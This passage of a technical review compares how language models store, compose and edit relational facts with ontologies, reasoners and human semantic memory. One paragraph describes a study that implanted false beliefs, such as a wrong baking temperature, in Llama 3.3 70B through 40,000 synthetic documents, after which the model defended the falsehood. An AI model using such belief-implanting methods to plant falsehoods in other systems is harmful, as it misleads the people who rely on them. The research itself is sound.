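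The good results from the prompt also depend on the form of the task. Detkov and colleagues gave the models a list of unlabelled connections among 50 to 60 nodes and asked for any node exactly two steps from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron found a direct neighbour 99% to 100% of the time, but a node two steps away only 9% to 40%. Unlike a Wikidata question, this task doesn't specify which relation to follow at each step, so the model has to search and avoid returning to the starting node.

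Some decline with question length is expected, given the theorem of Ravfogel and colleagues that a transformer answering in one pass needs extra storage for multi-hop questions. A database would answer all the Wikidata questions correctly at any length. The test did not cover closed models or models that write out "Steven Spielberg" before looking up the year. It also used only relations with a single value, which excludes queries such as "all films by directors born in 1946". The use of popular entities probably raised the models' scores, because much has been written about them and some of that text may state the combined fact outright.

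### Does composition depend on the training text?

That last possibility is hard to check in a released model, so for *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text gave single facts about everyone and, for one group only, also combined pairs of facts, for instance by giving the birthday of a person's friend.

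The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions about the second group but only 1% to 2% of two-hop questions, which is about chance level. Karmim and colleagues tried nine kinds of additional training text about the first group, and none helped with the second. Accuracy on two-hop questions about the first group rose to as much as 76%. Combined facts worked better as RDF triples than as sentences (71% against 54%), but the RDF version displaced other material, and accuracy on single facts about the second group fell to 40%. Texts that named the person linking the two facts helped only when the training also included texts that left that person out.

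The training text stated combined facts about the first group, so the models may simply have stored these as additional facts. Karmim and colleagues similarly conclude that this kind of training creates associations for particular people but no reusable method of composition. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near chance for both groups.

If the same were true of released models, their scores of 37% to 64% on two-hop questions might come mostly from memory. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) provides evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. After fine-tuning on invented facts, models including GPT-4o could not combine two new facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could combine a new fact with one learned in pretraining. No text could have contained those combinations, so the models must have composed at least some answers.

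The dependence on exposure may also come from the network's design. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented triples, only some of which also appeared in two-hop examples. Like the models of Johnston and colleagues, the network could combine a new pair of facts only if the second fact had appeared in a two-hop example. In their explanation, the lower layers find the middle entity and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. But when training presents that fact only on its own, the lower layers do the whole lookup and the upper layers just pass the answer on, so the upper layers don't learn to look it up. The researchers then built a looped network, which runs its input through the same layers twice. It could combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example, because the second pass used the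 same lookup as the first.

### Closed models, with and without written reasoning

Closed models have quickly become better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year found by adding the atomic number of technetium to 1900. GPT-4 answered 10% of two-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly. At four hops, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's scores were achieved with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question. Without it, the model scored 46% on two-hop and 18% on three-hop questions. Gemini also has no official way to turn off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround and could not fully rule out hidden reasoning.

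Later in 2026, Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared two OpenAI models on 24 handmade questions, at least 20 times each, with no reasoning tokens. One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a city's international airport is named, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

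| City | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows, as in *ImplicitHop*, but the fall begins at longer chains. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The test was informal and did not check the single facts separately, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports much higher performance on looking up chains of facts. Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects that looping gives it several chances to retrieve facts from the early layers. That would fit the experiment by Zhang and colleagues,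 though OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater intelligence rather than its loops.

Written reasoning helps a great deal, as long as the model knows the individual facts. For *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-hop questions, each with four answer options. One asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. The model has to identify the author as George Bernard Shaw and his home country as Ireland, calculate that N is 35, and find the party founded in 1933, Fine Gael.

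Chain of thought raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 49% to 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 55% to 73%. When a model could answer each of a question's four steps separately, its accuracy on the whole question averaged about 60% across the models tested without chain of thought, and 22 points higher with it. When a model got three of the four steps wrong, chain of thought made no difference. Every question includes a mathematical step, so some of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with combining facts. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so 73% is no longer a good estimate of the most that language models can achieve.

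### Changing one fact

If someone replaces the triple (*Jaws*, director, Steven Spielberg) with (*Jaws*, director, Ridley Scott), a query for the birth year of the film's director returns 1937 instead of 1946, because the query looks up the director each time it runs. As in the family example, rerunning the reasoner also updates whatever the axioms derive from that triple and leaves everything else unchanged.

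Knowledge editing aims to change a fact stored in a language model without retraining the model from scratch. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) judge an edit by four measures. If an edit changes a director, for example, the model should name the new director when asked (reliability), even when the question is reworded (generalisation), and should answer unrelated questions as before (locality). It should also get the consequences right, such as the new director's birth year (portability), a measure many earlier studies left out.

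Ren and colleagues compared methods that add new facts by changing a model's weights with a simple alternative that keeps the facts as text and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. The alternative did better under every condition they tested, and changing the weights consistently damaged the model's other abilities. Given the results of Detkov and colleagues, it makes sense that a fact in the prompt is easier to build on than one in the weights.

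To explain the damage, Ren and colleagues measured how much a model's internal vectors vary in different directions. In each layer they list for Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors vary millions of times more in the strongest direction than in the weakest. An edit that is small overall can therefore exceed the normal variation in the weak directions, and later layers may amplify the disturbance. Ren and colleagues don't assume that the weak directions carry important information, so their calculation supports a possible cause of the damage but doesn't prove that it is the main one.

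Editing a stored fact works much better when the model is trained on a large amount of text. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the temperature but didn't mention the statement, such as writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly, mostly failed to change the model's answers. Stating the falsehood in the prompt did change them, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the statement as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, usually changed the answers too, and the model defended the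 statement in debate.

The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A knowledge graph can also contain contradictory statements, but a reasoner can report the conflict if they violate an axiom.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with a reasoner more explicit in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. They used the rule miner AMIE3 to extract rules from a knowledge graph and had a language model turn the rules into questions. They then tested GPT-2 models whose stored facts had been edited. The models scored up to 24 points lower on these questions than on the edited facts.

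However, this is weak evidence about entailment. One example changes an actress's citizenship from British to Australian and counts a matching change in her husband's nationality as correct, because spouses usually share one. No sensible ontology would contain that axiom, so a reasoner would rightly leave his nationality unchanged. Some of the sample questions also have little to do with the rule behind them. The edits had little effect too, as the best model scored only 16 out of 100 on the edited facts after editing with ROME, a well-known method that changes a model's weights.

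Other tests of consequences can overstate a model's success. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 32% of the answers in its test of consequences appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could get them right by copying. *CRANE* (2026) reports that reasoning models that handle both images and text may reject the edited fact in their written reasoning, even when the usual measure shows near-perfect success. That measure feeds the model the expected answer piece by piece, without letting it reason.

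The synthetic documents of Slocum and colleagues come closest to what a reasoner does, but it takes 40,000 of them to make a change that takes one line in a knowledge graph, and nobody can list in advance which answers will change. They do affect a wider range of answers, because a reasoner updates only what its axioms cover. For example, it would adjust a bakery's maintenance budget only if somebody had written down how oven temperature affects an oven's lifespan.

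## How trained networks represent relations internally

Two networks can give the same answers about a family even if one has learned each answer separately and the other has vectors with recognisable parts for people, roles and classes. Researchers can rarely distinguish the two from their answers alone, so they also examine the vectors. Their findings are relevant to the sceptics' third premise, that a network has no parts that could serve as entities, relations or axioms.

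### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that predicts a property from a network's internal vectors. To test whether a language model's vectors distinguish mothers from other people, one could collect its vectors for a few hundred people, label each vector by whether the person is a mother, and train a simple classifier on most of them. If the classifier labels the remaining vectors correctly, the vectors contain information about who is a mother.

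A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its internal vectors. Suppose the vector is (1, 1) for every mother and (0, 0) for everybody else, and the later layers depend only on the first entry. A probe that reads the second entry is always right, although that entry doesn't affect the network's answers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) also warn, in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, that a classifier used as a probe may learn to solve the task on its own, which makes the network seem to contain more knowledge than it does.

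In an intervention, researchers change the vectors while the network is running and record how the output changes. In the example, setting a mother's second entry to 0 has no effect, while setting her first entry to 0 makes the network treat her as if she weren't a mother. Everything else in the calculation stays the same, so the change in the answer must come from the change in the vector. Only this kind of test can establish that a network uses a structure rather than merely containing it.

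### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues, with Smolensky among them, tested whether ordinary networks learn through training to bind fillers to roles by multiplication, as in Smolensky's tensor product representation. Their method, called DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. Choose a set of roles, such as "first letter" or "subject of the sentence". Then fit a formula that has one vector for each filler, one for each role, and a single table of weights and constants that resizes the result. Fitting brings the formula's output as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
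2. Remove the network's vectors and insert the ones calculated from the formula.
3. Count how often the rest of the network still produces a completely correct output.

One test case was a small recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. Its first half turns the list into a single vector, and its second half writes the reversed list from that vector. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the calculated vectors could replace the network's own at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten copies of the network. Positions counted from the end alone worked nearly as well, and positions counted from the start worked poorly, as one might expect for reversal. The substitution failed when all letters shared one role.

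Such a fit is far from guaranteed, because the formula is rigid. For example, changing the first letter from Q to V must change the vector by the same amounts whatever letters follow. Having more numbers to adjust doesn't ensure a good fit either. A scheme that defines each letter's role by its two neighbours has 729 roles, against 21 for positions from both ends, but it did worse. McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks, and the scheme using positions from both ends averaged at least 97% in all twelve combinations. In networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the input order is irrelevant, a single shared role worked reasonably well, so the networks encoded order mainly when their task required it.

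McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, drawing conclusions from syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning English sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the vectors of all input tokens that varied between examples, in all 25 layers, and the model had to write its answer from the replacements.

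The best roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter of the list x". Each token's vector also had to include the tokens before it, with their own roles. With these roles, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. This is strong evidence about how GPT-OSS represents a problem, but not about how it solves one, because the formula supplies the numbers and their places in the sum, and the model's own layers still have to compute −11. McCoy and colleagues also leave open how the network produces such vectors.

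### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

Because the formula adds up separate bindings, one can remove a single binding and put in another. For the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the edit is

new vector = old vector − (*clever* as the subject's adjective) + (*clever* as the object's adjective),

where each bracket stands for the vector that the formula assigns to that binding. After this edit, the network responds as though the lawyer were the clever one. The edit changes every number in the vector by a small, calculated amount, so it doesn't rely on any single number standing for "clever".

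McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 trials each, and on average 90% succeeded. Moving an adjective worked 98% of the time and moving a prepositional phrase 89%. In Python code, moving a letter from one list to another worked 95% of the time. To check whether the edits only shifted words along the sentence, they also tried edits that matched the word order but not the grammatical structure. These mostly failed, though some involving relative clauses worked about half the time.

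The edits also had to change the vectors of later tokens, which carry traces of the moved word. Editing only the word's own vector worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but it worked much less often for moving a word. GPT-OSS apparently stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and spreads its grammatical position over the vectors of many tokens.

A network could pass these tests with an independent vector for every pairing of a word with a role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left out certain pairings when they fitted the formula, then tested it on examples that contained them. If the network's vectors for pairings were independent, the formula could do no better than assign the leftover words to the leftover positions at random, which with three words would be right one time in six. The formulas usually did much better. The exceptions were GPT-OSS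 on arithmetic and a transformer that interleaves letters.

No pairings were withheld from GPT-OSS, so this result doesn't show that a network can handle combinations it has never seen. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that a network may develop regular vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

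The formula also fits imperfectly. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model computes for the full stop. For complex sentences and GPT-OSS's middle layer, it succeeded 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with vectors calculated from the formula, even though it was trained only on the model's own. The researchers conclude that the model's vectors follow the formula with some deviation, which the calculated vectors lack. They don't know whether the deviation is noise or serves a function. They also had to choose the roles by hand, and a scheme with more detail than the network uses would fit just as well. A good fit therefore shows that some description in roles and fillers works, but not which one the network uses.

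### Relations as linear maps

The roles in these experiments describe a text in the prompt. The relations in an ontology hold between entities, and a language model has to find the object in its weights. Hernandez and colleagues studied this step in GPT-J, an early open-weight model. When GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the", it computes a vector s for the name in a middle layer and later a vector o from which it predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. The researchers asked whether one simple formula could replace them for every musician:

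o ≈ βWs + b.

W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and β is a single number that corrects the size of the effect. To get W, the researchers calculated how o responds to small changes in s for eight example subjects and averaged the results. W therefore comes from the model's own computation rather than from training, as a probe's weights would.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested whether a linear map from GPT-J's representation of a subject could predict the related object. It covered 47 relations and used only facts that GPT-J gets right. For 48% of the relations, the map predicted the same next token as the full model for most subjects. Adding a fixed vector to the subject's representation, as TransE does, was much less accurate. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method agreed with the model more than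 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the executives of 69 companies. The model must find those names in a more complicated way.

Running a map backwards also gives the change in s that should switch GPT-J's output from "trumpet" to "guitar". Across relations, the maps that predicted the output well also changed it reliably (a correlation of 0.84), and for almost all relations the edits succeeded more often than the predictions.

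Linear maps like these can recover facts that the model's output contradicts. When the prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J repeated the error. On thousands of such prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2% of the time, while the linear map applied to the subject's vector did so 54% of the time.

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same idea in terms of triples. The subject and object are vectors, and each relation R has its own map, with weights W_R and constants b_R. This resembles a knowledge graph embedding, but GPT-J was not trained on triples.

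*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a linear map's success may depend on how ready the model already is to give the answer when an entity is mentioned, rather than on how linear the relation itself is. In OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, the linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. The paper compares such results with a readout that contains no information about the relation. This readout estimates what the model is ready to say after the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the entity's name in the gap. The higher it ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better that relation's linear map tended to work (a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations).

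A linear map therefore seems to work mainly when the subject's vector already contains the answer in a prominent form. This fits the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, where the subject's vector holds the answers and the rest of the network selects one. In a large model, the early layers would first have to add the answers to the vector.

The number of possible answers also matters. Maps for fathers and mothers, where nearly every subject has a different answer, did even worse than the readout predicted. Maps for relations with few answers did better, partly because both studies compare only the first token of each answer, which different answers can share. In the university test, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

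These maps also lack some properties of relations in an ontology. Each map takes a middle-layer vector as input but outputs a late-layer vector used to predict a word, so one can't feed the output of "mother of" straight into "employer of". Researchers calculate each map separately, so nothing ensures that the map from countries to capitals and the map from capitals to countries are inverses, which OWL guarantees with one axiom.

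### From a concept to its parent class

"Subclass of" and "type" are the relations that organise an ontology. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito et al., 2026) looks for them in four language models, using hierarchies of locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. A typical chain runs from Tokyo to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. The study includes part-whole chains like this one as well as true class hierarchies, and keeps only the links that a model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

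They calculated a linear map from a concept to its parent much as Hernandez and colleagues did, with a separate map for each domain and level. They then ran each map backwards to get a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan", averaged over known members. To identify a concept's parent, they chose the direction that best matched the concept's vector. To intervene, they subtracted the old parent's direction and added a new one, and counted a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old. They tested the maps on branches not used to calculate them. For example, maps based on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania were tested on places in Asia and Africa.

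| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, parent read correctly | Llama 3.2 3B, edit succeeds | Qwen3 14B, parent read correctly | Qwen3 14B, edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| Persons | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identify the right parent 80% of the time, but moving a vector along them changes the model's preference only 12% of the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, 56% of edits succeeded on average, compared with 0.1% of equally large changes in random directions, so success depends on the direction of the change and not just its size.

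However, the success criterion is lenient. In tests where only the direct parent should change, the new parent became the model's first choice in 31% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. The edits also had side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, they made 21% of previously correct answers incorrect for concepts that belonged to neither the old nor the new parent.

Maps transfer better between levels of a hierarchy than between domains. For Llama 3.1 8B, a separate map for each domain and level gave 75% accuracy in reading and 56% success in editing. One map per domain, shared by all its levels, gave 72% and 51%. A single map for all domains and levels gave 66% and 36%. When Sakata and colleagues applied a map from one domain to another, the map often still identified parents, but editing success dropped sharply and was close to zero for some pairs of domains. In RDFS, by contrast, "subclass of"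 has the same meaning for animals, companies and research topics.

Sakata and colleagues also argue that the domains have similar internal geometry, because their clouds of parent directions are closer in shape to each other than to clouds of vectors for ordinary nouns. This evidence is weaker because only the parent directions had passed through the fitted maps, and that processing may account for part of the difference.

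A further experiment by Sakata and colleagues comes closer to testing an axiom. If Tokyo were in France, it would also be in Western Europe and in Europe. They changed only the direct parent of places like Tokyo, then asked Llama 3.1 8B about each level separately. The model preferred the new country to the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56%, and the new continent in 63%. In at least 33% of cases, then, it must have preferred the new continent but still preferred the old country. A reasoner would never give this combination of answers, because it derives the continent from the country. In the model, the change reaches the higher levels by some other route. Perhaps the direction for "part of France" includes general European features that affect the continent more easily than the country.

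### Memorised graphs with a geometry

Researchers often describe a network's memory for arbitrary facts as associative, meaning that each entity has an arbitrary vector and a separate table of weights records which entities occurred together. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks tend instead to arrange the vectors so that their positions reflect the shape of the whole graph of connections between entities.

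The two kinds of memory compute the score for a pair of entities u and v differently:

associative: u · Wv
geometric: u · v

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Nina have vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°. Ruth and Tom are neighbours in the graph, as are Tom and Nina, and each pair has a geometric score of 0.87. Ruth and Nina score 0.5, even if no training example mentions both of them. A stranger at 150° scores −0.87 with Ruth. In an associative memory with unrelated vectors, Ruth would score 0 with both Nina and the stranger.

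The main test used graphs in which many separate paths lead outwards from one central node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a transformer only on pairs of neighbouring nodes. In the model's internal representation, the outermost node of each path was closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths, although those two nodes had never appeared together in training. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, showed the same effect more strongly.

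This geometry can replace a chain of lookups. In another experiment, the models were given only the outermost node of a path and had to name the first node without writing out the steps between them. They learned all the neighbouring pairs, plus the answers for 75% of the paths. Their accuracy on the remaining paths reached 100%, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and paths of up to ten steps. By comparison, the GPT-2 models of Karmim and colleagues were near chance on two-hop questions about people for whom the training text gave only single facts.

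The difference probably lies in the task. Each path forms its own cluster, so a model only has to pick the neighbour of the central node that is most similar to the outermost one. This method doesn't work for "Who is the mother of Tom's wife?", because several people are close to Tom and the answer depends on how they are related. The links in these graphs have no labels, so closeness can only mean that two nodes are connected somehow. In its simplest form, the geometric score is also the same in both directions, a defect it shares with DistMult.

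It isn't clear why training produces this geometric arrangement. On small graphs, the same networks could memorise all the pairs with fixed random vectors, so they had enough capacity for an associative memory. Training also finds the associative solution in two steps, compared with about a hundred for the geometric one. In a simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to training's tendency to emphasise the broadest patterns in the graph, but they have no full explanation for transformers. They also expect a geometric memory to have drawbacks. Retrieval becomes approximate, the model may invent links between nearby entities, and changing one fact may disturb others.

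### Whether this amounts to an ontology

These vectors contain much of an ontology's vocabulary. Words have reassignable roles, some relations act as maps that apply to new subjects, and concepts have directions that represent their parent classes. The third premise of the sceptical argument is therefore wrong about entities and relations, at least for the networks and relations where interventions succeed.

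An axiom, by contrast, covers every member of a class. Vectors could express one in principle. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), mammals add (0, 1, 0) and birds add (0, 0, 1). Every mammal vector then has a 1 in the first entry, and changing it into a bird vector leaves that entry the same, so "every mammal is an animal" holds for any vector built this way. Sakata and colleagues describe earlier work by Park and colleagues that found this kind of arrangement in the last layer of language models, where the direction for a general class is at right angles to the directions that separate its subclasses.

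The axiom holds only if the vectors follow the pattern, and nothing in ordinary training ensures that they do for every entity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of Sakata and colleagues correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but gave "fish" at the next level up. They placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and, one level higher, in Eastern Asia. Some of these errors must come from the maps, since the model had answered the same questions correctly in the multiple-choice test. For the edited places, the model's own answers put a city in one continent and in a country on another, which is evidence that the model itself is inconsistent.

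When someone adds a new species of dolphin to an ontology, the axioms imply that it is a mammal. With a network, one can only ask about the new species and check the answer, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the network will be right about the next species.

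## Neural and symbolic models of human semantic memory

People who hear about a new species of dolphin assume, without being told, that it breathes air and has a heart. Psychologists call the general knowledge behind such judgements semantic memory, to distinguish it from memories of events in one's own life. Some have modelled it as a hierarchy of classes, much like an ontology, and others as a neural network. Researchers have compared both kinds of model with data on how quickly adults answer simple questions, what children learn first, and what patients with brain disease lose first.

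### Collins and Quillian's hierarchy

In the 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian needed a compact way to store general knowledge for a program that could understand text. His network stores each property once, with the most general class it applies to. "Can sing" is stored with canary, "can fly" with bird and "has skin" with animal. "Is a" links connect canary to bird and bird to animal, so the program follows two links to find out whether canaries have skin. An RDFS class hierarchy works in nearly the same way, using "subclass of" instead of "is a".

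Quillian's scheme and OWL treat exceptions differently. In Quillian's scheme, "cannot fly" is stored directly with ostrich and overrides what the program would find higher in the hierarchy. OWL has no overriding. If an ontology states that every bird flies, that ostriches are birds and that no ostrich flies, it follows that there are no ostriches.

The psychologist Allan Collins saw that the program could also be a theory of human memory. If people climb links too, and each link takes time, they should confirm "A canary can sing" faster than "A canary can fly", and that faster than "A canary has skin". In 1969 Collins and Quillian reported experiments in which people read such sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false. Each extra level added about 75 milliseconds, according to Baylor University's *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a chapter of a laboratory manual.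 The increase was about the same for sentences about properties and those about classes, such as "A canary is an animal". Collins and Quillian made no such prediction for false sentences, because people can reject "A shark plays basketball" for many reasons.

The answer times fit the theory well, but the sentences differed in how familiar they were as well as in the number of links. People hear about canaries singing more often than about their skin. *Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2003) reviews later studies that found answer times also depend on how often a property comes up and which other properties it tends to accompany. When researchers controlled for such factors, the faster answers for specific properties could disappear.

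Typicality effects were harder still to reconcile with the hierarchy. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a chicken is a bird, although both are one link away from "bird". Rips, Shoben and Smith found in 1973 that people also confirm that a chicken is an animal faster than they confirm that it is a bird. In Quillian's network, the only route from "chicken" to "animal" passes through "bird", so confirming that a chicken is an animal should take longer.

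### Later symbolic models

Collins and Elizabeth Loftus responded in 1975 with a looser network, in which links differ in strength and a concept can have direct links to several others. Activation spreads outwards from both concepts in a sentence. According to a University of Minnesota textbook, a person accepts "A dog is an animal" when the activation from "dog" meets the activation from "animal". The same mechanism explains why people read "dog" faster after "animal" than after "furniture". A strong direct link between chicken and animal would also explain the chicken result. However, researchers can adjust the strength of every link to fit almost any set of answer times, so the model predicts much less than the original did.

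In 1974, Smith, Shoben and Rips replaced the hierarchy with a list of features for each concept. In their model, people judge whether a robin is a bird by comparing the two lists. Robins share more features with the general idea of a bird than chickens do, so the comparison is quicker for robins. The number of levels between two classes has no effect of its own.

Neither approach covers all the evidence. Hampton (1997) measured how long people took to categorise 531 words from 12 categories. A word's typicality predicted the time, as one would expect if people compare features. How often people name the word when listing members of the category also predicted the time, independently of typicality, which suggests that they retrieve some memberships directly.

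In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic taught people new material to remove the influence of familiar associations. The first experiment used coloured shapes with an implicit hierarchy, in which, for example, all the brown shapes might be large. The second used nested classes of invented bugs, and the third used an explicit tree of new categories. Answer times did not follow the hierarchical model in any of these experiments. The pattern that Collins and Quillian had predicted appeared only in the fourth, where people learned the hierarchy as pairs of new class names and so had little information beyond the names.

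Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and draw inferences from it, but find this difficult and do it only when they have no alternative, as when they hear about an unfamiliar class. Anyone told that a friend has bought a muffelet, a new kind of dog, can infer that it has four legs and probably barks. The experiments don't settle how people store familiar classes, because knowledge that people have used for years may work differently from material they learned an hour ago. But there is other evidence that everyday classification is not a chain of "subclass of" axioms. Hampton found in 1982 that people sometimes accept that one class falls under a second and the second under a third, yet deny that the first falls under the third, which a reasoner using such axioms cannot do.

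### The Rumelhart network

The hierarchical models also do not explain how people acquire the hierarchy. Somebody has to decide which classes to include and where each property goes, and many properties do not fit neatly into it. Most plants have leaves, but pines have needles.

Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1981 that a network could pass properties on to similar items without "is a" links, although he had to design the vectors by hand. The family-tree network of 1986 showed that backpropagation removed that need. The psychologist David Rumelhart then simplified Hinton's design and applied it to Quillian's domain of living things.

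Rumelhart's network has an input unit for each of eight items: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Four more input units represent the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Each item activates a layer of eight units, whose values are its embedding. The next layer combines the embedding with the relation, and the output layer has one unit for each possible completion. Given "canary" and "can", the trained network activates "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". The canary and the robin activate many of the same outputs because their embeddings are similar, not because the network stores properties of birds in general.

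Rumelhart also tested whether the network could generalize to a new concept. He added an input unit for "sparrow" and trained only the weights from that unit to the embedding layer, using just the facts that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing. The sparrow's embedding came to resemble those of the robin and the canary, and the network then indicated that sparrows can fly and have wings and feathers, although none of these facts about sparrows were in its training. A symbolic reasoner would draw the same conclusions from one "subclass of" triple. Unlike a reasoner, the network also gave intermediate values to properties that only some birds have.

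Rogers and McClelland built their theory of human semantic memory on this network because it learns in an order similar to children's. At first all eight embeddings are nearly alike. Plants and animals separate first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species. Frank Keil found something similar in 1979 when he asked children whether it was silly to say, for example, that a rock could be an hour long. One kindergartner agreed that a chair, milk and recess could be heavy, but not a secret. Older children made finer distinctions. Mandler and McDonough (1993) let nine-month-old babies handle a series of toy birds, then offered them a new bird and a toy plane. The babies preferred the plane, but they showed no comparable preference between dogs and horses until about twelve months. Critics suspect that babies in such studies respond to how the toys look rather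 than to what kind of thing they are. Later experiments by Sabina Pauen weaken this objection, because babies distinguished furniture from animals even when the toys looked more alike across the two classes than within them.

Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, lose these distinctions in the reverse order, the most specific first. Asked to name a picture of an eagle, one patient said "duck" in September 1991, "bird" six months later and "horse" a year after that. Elizabeth Warrington, who described such patients in 1975, found that they could still confirm that a canary has skin when they no longer knew that it can sing. This is hard to reconcile with Collins and Quillian's model, which places "can sing" closest to the canary and "has skin" furthest away. Warrington kept the hierarchy but proposed that people enter it at the top, from the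 most general category.

The network loses specific knowledge before general knowledge without needing an extra assumption. A canary occupies a small region of the embedding space, inside a larger region for birds, which lies inside a still larger one for animals. When Rogers and McClelland added random noise to an embedding to imitate the loss of brain cells, a little noise pushed the canary out of its own region but left it among the birds. Pushing it out of the animal region took more noise.

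### Why broad distinctions come first

Simulations show that a network learns in this order, but not why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found an exact answer for a simpler network with two tables of weights and no bend between them:

predicted properties = W₂W₁x,

where x identifies the item. Such a network can compute nothing that a single table could not, but it learns differently.

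Two birds and two fish are enough to show how. The training data say which item has which property:

| Property | Robin | Canary | Salmon | Eel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has a red breast | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| is yellow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has pink flesh | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| is snake-shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

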